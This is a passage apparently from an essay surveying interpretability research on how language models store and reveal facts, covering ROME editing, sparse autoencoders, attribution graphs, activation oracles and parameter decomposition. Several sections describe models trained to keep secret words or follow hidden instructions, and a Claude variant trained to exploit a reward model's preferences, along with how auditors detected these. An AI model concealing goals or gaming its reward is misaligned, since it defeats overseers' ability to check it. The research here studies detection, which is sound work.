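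In practice, editing a fact did modest damage to the model's knowledge of similar subjects. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 false edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time, such as changing the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The false answer became more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they rephrased the prompt. On facts about similar subjects, which the edits should not have changed, the model preferred the right answer 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Making the edits by ordinary fine-tuning of one layer instead reduced this to 40.4 per cent.

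These scores only require one answer to be more probable than another, which is a weaker condition than believing it. The edits also work in only one direction. A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would change their answers about both the Space Needle and Seattle's famous landmark, but changing both of the model's answers takes two separate edits.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

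If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. ROME usually edits this model somewhere in layers 4 to 9, with layer 6 as the default. Tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME still changed them. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at the other layers tested, except the last.

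At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13, so facts that tracing located more strongly in that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to overwrite there. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

A method that nearly always succeeds leaves little variation to explain, so Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and other tasks, including making the model forget a fact. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and that an edit in one layer can override information built up in other layers.

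This weakens ROME as evidence about storage more than it weakens causal tracing, which may still be right about which layers carry a fact during a run. A successful edit doesn't show that anyone has found the original fact, because an edit can override it without locating it. The forgetting experiments are the most discouraging results for anyone who wants to remove knowledge rather than add it.

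### Fifteen hundred athletes

In 2023 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to explain the lookup itself, neuron by neuron. It studied a narrow task, in which the model Pythia 2.8B is given the name of one of about 1,500 athletes and must identify their sport as baseball, basketball or American football. The team found that five MLP layers performed most of the lookup for two-token names. The input to these layers was the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. Even with the rest of the model simplified, the five layers gave the correct sport for 86 per cent of the athletes in a filtered set.

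The simplest explanation would be neurons that each recognise a full name. A neuron computing ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, fires for Michael Jordan and stays silent for Michael Smith. To save space, each neuron could do this for several athletes, and several neurons could share each athlete. The team found three things that this does not predict:

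- Cutting the connections between the five layers hurt performance, so the layers were building on one another's results.
- A neuron that recognises Michael Jordan should help with everything the model knows about him. The team tested nine facts, and the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- In the neurons that fed directly into the answer, only about 23 per cent (the median) of the signal specific to a full name arose in those neurons themselves. Earlier layers had already computed much of it.

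They next tested the hypothesis that early layers scramble each name into a vector unlike any other, and later layers look up the sport from that vector. Their reasoning was that if the layers merely added up name parts, a neuron that fired for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also have to fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. If the hypothesis were right, a classifier should not be able to identify the sport from the early layers' output. But a simple classifier was right 50 per cent of the time from the name vectors alone, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and it improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers did break up the sums as predicted, so the hypothesis may be partly true, but the team found this weaker form very hard to test.

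One neuron did seem to stand for baseball. It fired more strongly for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89 per cent of the time, and removing it made the model noticeably worse on baseball players. But it also fired on the word "External" in "External Links".

After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, the team largely gave up on explaining the lookup and suspected there might be little to explain. The network that did clock arithmetic was readable because addition follows a rule, which the researchers could recognise in the weights. No rule connects the name George Brett with baseball, so a network has to memorise each such pair, and the shortest description of what it has memorised may be the list of pairs. Anyone who already has the names can produce that list by running the model on each one.

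### How much can a model store?

Other researchers have measured how many facts a network can store, without trying to locate them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Since they drew the details at random, they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. A birth date, for example, was one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, so specifying it takes about 16 bits. All the details about one person come to about 48 bits, not counting the name. After enough training, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per weight.

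Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, and measured how much having the model shortened a description of the strings. Their figure is the raw capacity for memorising sequences, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted knowledge that a model can use flexibly, for instance to answer a question about a birthday it has only seen in a biography.

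For a model with 7 billion weights, the two figures imply the following, with the size of the weights themselves for comparison.

| What is counted | Bits per weight | Total bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 14 billion | 1.75 GB |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 25.2 billion | 3.15 GB |
| The weights, in a common 16-bit format | 16 | 112 billion | 14 GB |

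Fourteen billion bits would hold the details of nearly 300 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

A real model of this size probably stores fewer facts. Models stored 2 bits per weight after training on each fact about 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each. The measurement also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per weight in a test with random labels.

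Even at the higher figures, a complete list of facts would fit on a cheap memory stick. Making the list is hard because each item takes up so little of the model, not because the list would be long. A ten-page laboratory protocol has perhaps 30,000 characters, and well-compressed English needs roughly one bit per character. At 2 bits per weight, the protocol would need the capacity of 15,000 weights, or about two in every million.

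Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models with no MLP layers stored nearly 2 bits per weight. Attention layers can evidently store facts without them, so searching only the MLP layers risks missing some, even if models usually store most facts about a subject there.

### Locating and editing facts since 2025

Recent work supports the general findings of causal tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, two of which fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In all four, MLP layers at the subject's last token mattered most at the early stage. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced 100 entities and found that disabling MLP layers did much more harm than disabling attention.

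Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models recall a fact through several mechanisms at once, each adding some support for the right answer. If so, a researcher who finds one mechanism may have missed the others.

Editing looks weaker than it did in 2022. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that most methods damage a model's other abilities, and that an edited model may pass a controlled test but not use the new fact when it generates text freely. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes edited facts as often unstable and liable to revert to the original when other information interferes. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that models fail to update related facts after an edit, particularly for well-known subjects. These results are what we would expect if editing mostly adds a new association on top of the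 old one.

The best evidence that researchers can find an association in the weights comes from *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026). Vigouroux and Sharkey adapted parameter decomposition, which splits weights into simple parts that add up to the original. They searched only for the parts that handle chosen inputs, rather than splitting the whole model, and left everything else in a remainder. Each part reads one direction in the activations and writes another.

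Training adjusts the parts to meet two requirements. On the chosen inputs, a small number of parts must reproduce the model's output even when an adversarial procedure switches off the other parts to whatever extent does the most harm. On ordinary text, those other parts stay on, and training penalises parts that are active unnecessarily. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left out the ordinary text, the resulting parts worked on the chosen inputs, but removing them caused heavy side effects elsewhere.

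They tried the method on a model with 12 layers and about 85 million weights, not counting embeddings. The model had memorised the endings of two conventional lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The search found 248 parts, some of which were active for only one of the two lines. Removing those parts erased the endings and barely changed predictions on other text.

They then predicted that swapping the output directions of two pairs of parts would swap the endings. The edited model did write "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np", and it still used both abbreviations normally elsewhere. One of the two pairs was in an attention layer, which ROME does not edit.

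This is stronger evidence than a ROME edit because the researchers used what they had found to remove the old association instead of overriding it, and to rewire the model in a way that the search had not trained the parts to allow. However, they tried the exchange on only these two pairs, and they call the task relatively easy because it involves short, fixed phrases. The model is also tiny by current standards.

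Another concern is that if a model has two mechanisms for the same job, the method may find one and leave the other in the remainder. A rough check found no sign of this for the two Python phrases, but some sign in a broader experiment on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. In that experiment, the researchers used a smaller model and extracted 1,638 parts that together predicted CSS fairly well and other languages badly. They could not simply delete these parts to make the model forget CSS, because many were also used for other text. Someone trying to remove virology from a model might well find that many of the parts involved are also used for the rest of biology.

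### How readable is a single fact?

Researchers can usually locate a known fact to a range of layers and a position in the text. They have narrowed it down to particular pieces of weight matrices only for very simple associations in small models. In those cases they can also describe what the pieces do, and the exchange of "np" and "pd" shows that such a description can be used to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. For ordinary facts about people and places, researchers can mostly give only a summary, such as "these layers recall what the model knows about the subject". More exact descriptions tend to hold about as well as the one for the baseball neuron.

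Nobody has yet listed the facts stored in a model's weights. Every method in this section starts from something the researcher already knows, such as a sentence about the Space Needle, a set of athletes' names, or a line of Python. Vigouroux and Sharkey's method is an advance because researchers can use it without knowing what the model does with an input, but they still have to choose the input. A developer who suspects that a model has memorised a particular protocol could use such methods to look for it, but they offer much less help to a developer who doesn't know what to suspect.

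## What has been learned by watching a model as it runs?

A researcher who doesn't know what to look for can record a model's activations on a large amount of text and have a program search the activations for recurring patterns. From 2023 to 2025 most of this work used sparse autoencoders to find these patterns, called features. Since then several groups have gone back to studying neurons, and others have trained language models to describe activations in plain English.

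### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder takes one activation vector x from a language model, such as the residual stream at a middle layer, and rewrites it as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from those activities:

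x̂ = W_dec f + b

The list f has one number for each feature, and most of the numbers are zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b and b_enc are offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible over a huge number of recorded vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activity of all the features, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

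The triangle of features A, B and C, 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the dictionary already contains the three directions and the model produces x = (1, 0) because A is active. One unit of A rebuilds x perfectly. Because the three directions add up to zero, two units of A plus one each of B and C also rebuild it perfectly, so both descriptions have zero reconstruction error. With λ = 0.1, the first has a loss of 0.1 and the second 0.4, so training favours the single feature. However, 0.95 units of A has a slightly lower loss than either (0.0975), because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Autoencoders of this kind therefore underestimate how active features are, and some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the few most active features.

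The method assumes that the sparsest description is the right one, which is a reasonable guess about language but still a guess.

An autoencoder gives each feature a direction but no label. Researchers collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and a person or a language model writes a label based on them. Researchers then test the label by raising or lowering the feature's activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. In Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

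The largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues made for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, which is the source of Amodei's "over 30 million". About 65 per cent of these were never active on the sample they checked. If a small model contains a billion concepts, as Amodei guessed, the active features covered closer to 1 per cent of them than 3 per cent. The researchers also had more direct evidence of gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but they found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

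In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features they made for GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary evidently missed parts of the activations that were important for its predictions, and researchers could not read those parts.

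### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A dictionary of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

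To find out, the researchers built a replacement model in which a sparse dictionary substitutes for the MLP layers. The dictionary, called a cross-layer transcoder, had 30 million features across all the layers. It predicts the MLP layers' output, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. The researchers kept the original model's attention patterns on the prompt and added an error term wherever the features failed to match the original activations. A program then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as lines. The researchers removed the weak lines and grouped similar features by hand.

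In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. Together they activated features that make it write "Austin". The graph also had a direct line from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised shortcut contributed too.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it answered with something other than a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the California features, and substituted them for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because if Claude had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, the substitution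 would not be expected to produce the capital of California. When they substituted places that were not US states, they sometimes had to amplify the features much more to change the answer.

Some of the other checks are less informative. The technique for suppressing a feature holds the earlier layers at fixed values, so part of the agreement between graph and model is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's final output, where agreement is not guaranteed.

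They also found signs of planning that the text alone could not have shown. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Claude write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they tried.

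"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When a graph worked, an experienced person could usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, but needed more time to check it. That is quick for a research result but far too slow for making an inventory of what a model knows, although AI agents may reduce the human work.

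Another problem is that different dictionaries split concepts differently, and larger ones tend to make finer divisions. One of the Texas features, for example, was mainly active on text about Texan law and government, which had nothing to do with the question about Dallas. The total number of features therefore depends partly on the dictionary, which makes it hard to say what fraction of a model's features anyone has found.

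### Back to neurons

Researchers adopted autoencoders largely because they believed that neurons were unreadable. Arora and colleagues tested this belief in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this difference in probability, kept only the most important neurons, and set the rest to their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the difference, and without them it almost disappeared. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller than the circuits made of neurons.

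Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they examined an MLP layer's output, after the layer has added its neurons' contributions together. Arora and colleagues got circuits about a hundred times smaller by examining the neurons before that step. The rest of the improvement came from a better way of estimating each neuron's influence.

They then repeated the Dallas experiment. Out of 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with different units. Turning the groups up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. The agreement between the two studies makes it more likely that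 both teams found a real mechanism. But this account omits the 234 neurons that weren't picked, and the researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Cammarata goes further and disputes the evidence that turned researchers away from studying individual neurons. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also re-examined a circuit that he and Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car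 feature there, some later neuron should recover it from those dog neurons, but he found none that did.

His alternative explanation is that neurons grow by branching into related material during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron looks like an odd mixture to someone who hasn't followed its history.

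In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates 90 per cent, but comparing the two figures overstates the improvement in reading, because they measure different things in different models. The earlier project scored how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activity, whereas he now asks whether the neuron has one main job. His essay reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

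Shone and Dunlap offer another reason the counts differ so much. They judge a neuron by what it contributes to the output, whereas most earlier work judged it by the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model write "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking at its inputs would say it mixes computer security and the Bible. Its contribution is the same in both cases, so by their measure it is perfectly clean.

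Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable. This is encouraging for anyone who already knows which fact to look for. But a description of the John neuron doesn't include who wrote the fourth Gospel, because that information lies in how the neuron combines with others.

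A rough calculation suggests how much such descriptions must leave out. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons and 8 billion weights. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it could store 16 billion bits of facts, or about 35,000 bits per neuron. Even if it used only a twentieth of that capacity, it would store about 1,750 bits per neuron, while a 100-character description contains about 100. Correct descriptions of every neuron would therefore be a good guide to the model, but they would not list everything it knows.

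Tigges and colleagues found that weak neuron activity matters surprisingly little on average. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in use at each step, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Their descriptions work best for the strong activity that remained. However, because the 2.9 per cent is an average, a model could lose every fact it had about an obscure toxin without visibly changing that figure.

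None of this rules out superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because computing with overlapping features creates a lot of noise and space is much scarcer in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B the stream is only 4,096 numbers wide, and all 459,000 neurons write to it, so their directions have to overlap. Linsefors's view would fit both the neuron results and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where storing three features in two dimensions caused the overlap. If it is correct, neurons are the better place to look for separate concepts. But Linsefors argues from theory and small experiments, and nobody has settled the question in a large model.

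Neurons are also convenient because researchers don't have to train anything to get them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Asking a second model what the activations mean

The newest tools skip the dictionary and produce sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. A researcher runs the original on some text, records its activation vectors, and adds them to the oracle's own residual stream at a row of placeholder tokens:

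h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and v is the recorded vector. The formula scales v to the same length as h so that v is strong enough to affect the oracle without disrupting it. The researcher then asks a question in English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the original model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to guess the words just before or after the recorded ones. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took ten hours on one high-end chip.

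Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of the open model Gemma 2 9B would give hints about a secret word but never output the word itself. The oracle identified the word from activations alone 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. On a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier tool.

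In another test, which bears directly on stored knowledge, the researchers trained models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then ran the models on a prompt containing only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for the open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for copies without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. The prompt contained none of these facts, so the model must have retrieved them from its weights and the oracle must have detected some of them.

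But the open models themselves gave the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time when asked directly. When a model will reveal what it knows, asking it works much better than reading its activations. An oracle is mainly useful when a model conceals something, and the oracle's answers then need checking. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong, and answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

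A right answer can also be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as anyone reading the text could. The test with invented biographies rules this out, but many other tests do not. If an oracle doesn't mention something, the activation may still represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training.

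Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to build in a check. One model turns an activation into a short description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the second succeeds. A score of 0 means the rebuilt activation is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is a perfect copy. Each pair of models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

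The method has already helped find an error in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The team also repeated the rabbit experiment. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes throughout a description, turned it back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

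A false description can still produce a good reconstruction. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small Qwen model. An autoencoder with the normal starting examples scored 0.70 for reconstruction. Another with deliberately false starting examples scored 0.68, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The false descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly and stay roughly on topic, which may have been enough to rebuild most of the activation.

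Even the normal version made plausible statements only 7.6 per cent of the time at the end of training. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was much better, but its accuracy fell as its statements became more specific. According to the same essay, 64 per cent of its statements about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of those about names and other entities and 24 per cent of those about details. This makes it less useful to anyone worried about dangerous knowledge, who needs to know whether the model has the right strain, quantity and temperature. Statements about such details are the least reliable, while the general topic, such as virology, is often obvious from the question the model has just received.

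Descriptions in words may also have a more basic limit. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a privileged set of representations that a model can report and use in flexible reasoning, on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". A tool that reads out what a model is ready to put into words will cover these representations much better than the automatic processing.

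### Chess, genomes and Alzheimer's disease

Researchers already knew most of what they have so far found in the activations, such as the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. In a few cases, though, people have learned something new.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from those it considers and rejects. They kept a direction only if it seemed characteristic of AlphaZero's games but not of human games, and if a weaker version of the program could learn to choose better moves in new positions by training on examples of it.

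Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and solved further puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. Because there were four players, each compared only with their own earlier score, it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than practice. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, not written definitions, so the researchers passed on knowledge they had located without describing it in words.

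Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, is a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. The largest version was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Researchers from Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a version with 7 billion weights. They found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for elements of protein structure, and for DNA that viruses have inserted into bacterial genomes. The virus feature was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. Nobody had given the model labels for any of these, but biologists already had labels for them, and the researchers recognised most of the features by comparing them with existing annotations. Evo 2 is therefore better evidence that a network can learn biology without labels than that people have learned new biology from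 a network.

The work on Alzheimer's disease comes closer to a new scientific finding. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (Wang et al., Goodfire, January 2026) examined a model that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Researchers can now measure fragment lengths in other patients and test whether they indicate the disease, without using the network. Whether this becomes a useful medical test depends on the results in those patients, not on how well anyone can read the model.

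These networks are easier to learn from than a general language model because each handles only one kind of input and experts can check the findings independently. For example, a grandmaster can play out a position, and a doctor can measure another blood sample. Still, the three cases show that networks can contain useful knowledge that people lack, and that people can sometimes extract it. In each case, the researchers knew which subject to investigate.

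### Knowledge that no input calls up

Activations exist only while a model is processing something, so all these methods depend on the inputs researchers choose. Suppose a model has learned a procedure whose subject comes up once in every 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons with a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would have about a 10 per cent chance of mentioning that subject at all. If it did, a single mention would probably not change the description of a neuron that responds to thousands of other passages.

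Bad habits are easier to detect in a running model than knowledge is. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed preferences of the automated system that scores models during training, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Lindsey and colleagues expected the features for these preferences to be active only where they were relevant, but found them active in every conversation with the assistant. A researcher could therefore notice such a habit from almost any prompt, whereas there is no reason to expect knowledge of how to grow a virus to be active when the prompt is unrelated to it.

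An autoencoder's usefulness also depends on the text used to train it. In earlier experiments with the same model, AI agents used an autoencoder to look for the hidden motive. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training text included the documents that had taught the model about the preferences, and failed when it didn't. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a search engine for those documents. Agents with natural language autoencoders could succeed without such text, but these autoencoders began as copies of the model under investigation, so their weights already held some of what the agents were looking for.

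Some methods depend less on inputs. Tigges and colleagues had a model use a neuron's description to write new text, and some of it activated the neuron more strongly than anything in their 10 billion tokens. Researchers can also start from the weights. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and built methods that use the difference to find a trained behaviour. This works for what fine-tuning has added, but most of what a model knows about biology comes from its original training, and there is no earlier version without that knowledge to compare it with. Parameter decomposition examines the weights more directly.

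Unexplained neurons are easier to notice than features missing from a learned dictionary. If an autoencoder's training text never mentions a pathogen, its dictionary will probably have no feature for it, and nothing will show that the feature is missing. A neuron that never activates on the sample text is still in the weights, so a researcher can see that nobody has explained it. But if a model represents a fact with a combination of neurons that also have ordinary uses, every one of those neurons could be described accurately without the fact appearing in any description.

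## Can the weights themselves be broken into readable parts?

Descriptions of neurons and features show what a model represents at a given moment, but not what causes that representation. In the Dallas example, features for Texas became active after features for Dallas. The model's knowledge that Dallas is in Texas is in the weights that connect the two. The weights also determine how the model will respond to Houston, or to a city that nobody has yet put in a prompt.

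With the transcoders behind attribution graphs, researchers study a replacement of a different design rather than the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that this makes it hard to know which of the real weights to change, or how the model will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text. Their alternative, parameter decomposition, splits the original weights into parts, and any combination of these parts is a set of weights that the same architecture could run. Vigouroux and Sharkey later adapted this method to find the two Python phrases.

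### Splitting a matrix

One can write any weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each term is a column times a row, the same rank-one form as a ROME edit. When the matrix multiplies an activation vector x, the term contributes u_c scaled by v_cᵀx, which measures how strongly x points in the direction v_c. The term therefore reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

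However, the same matrix can be written as many such sums. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of one part that reads and writes (1, 0) and another that reads and writes (0, 1). It is also the sum of one part that reads and writes (0.71, 0.71) and another that reads and writes (0.71, −0.71). Suppose the model only ever gives this matrix vectors that lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each input then needs only one part of the first pair, but both parts of the second. The first pair is the better description, but we have to know how the model uses the matrix to tell.

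Two methods published in 2025 chose among the possible ways to write the weights as a sum of parts. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, every part was as large as the entire model, so a thousand parts took a thousand times the memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition used rank-one parts, which took less memory, and switched parts off at random to test which ones an input needed. Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, but nobody had used either to split a full language model.

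### Four requirements and a test by ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, did this in April 2026 with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It trains the parts to meet four requirements:

- Faithful to the parameters: the parts, together with a small remainder Δ, add up to the original weights.
- Minimal: as few parts as possible matter for any one input.
- Faithful to the mechanism: the parts that matter for an input are enough to produce the model's output, whichever of the other parts are on or off.
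- Simple: each part does as little as possible. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix, so training also penalises parts that matter too often.

To apply the middle two, a separate network estimates the importance g of every part at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training program then runs the model with altered weights:

W' = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

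A part with importance 1 has to stay on, while a part with importance 0 can have any setting from 0 (off) to 1 (on), and so can the remainder. Training penalises any change this causes in the model's predictions. Tens of thousands of parts have too many combinations of settings to test them all, so the program tries random ones and also searches for the combination that changes the predictions most. This search is the main difference from the 2025 methods.

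The output must survive switching off the unimportant parts in every combination, because a test that only switches them all off together can be cheated. Bushnaq and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which someone invents a separate part for each sentence in the training text, chosen so that it alone gives the right prediction for that sentence. Switching on only the right part each time would reproduce the model perfectly, although the parts have nothing to do with how the model works. The stricter test catches this because the parts for other sentences may also be on, which would spoil the prediction.

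### Ten thousand parts

To try this, the team trained a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split the 24 matrices outside the embeddings into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 parts had an importance above zero at each token, or 2.1 per cent of the live ones.

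The live parts contain about as many numbers as the matrices they came from. Each part has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 of them contain between 15 and 38 million. The advantage is that people can look at the parts one at a time.

Many of the parts have recognisable functions. In one attention layer, a part active on forms of "to be" and another active on "it" together detect phrases such as "it is". Other parts span several attention heads, although researchers have usually worked within individual heads. One head in that layer mostly attends to the previous token, but the pair of parts responsible also has substantial weight in other heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

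The number of parts also depends less on the researchers' choices than the number of features in a dictionary does. When the team made eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different definition of "in use"), whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This matters for anyone who wants a complete list, because the total, at least, seems to be a property of the model.

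### How much of the model do the parts reproduce?

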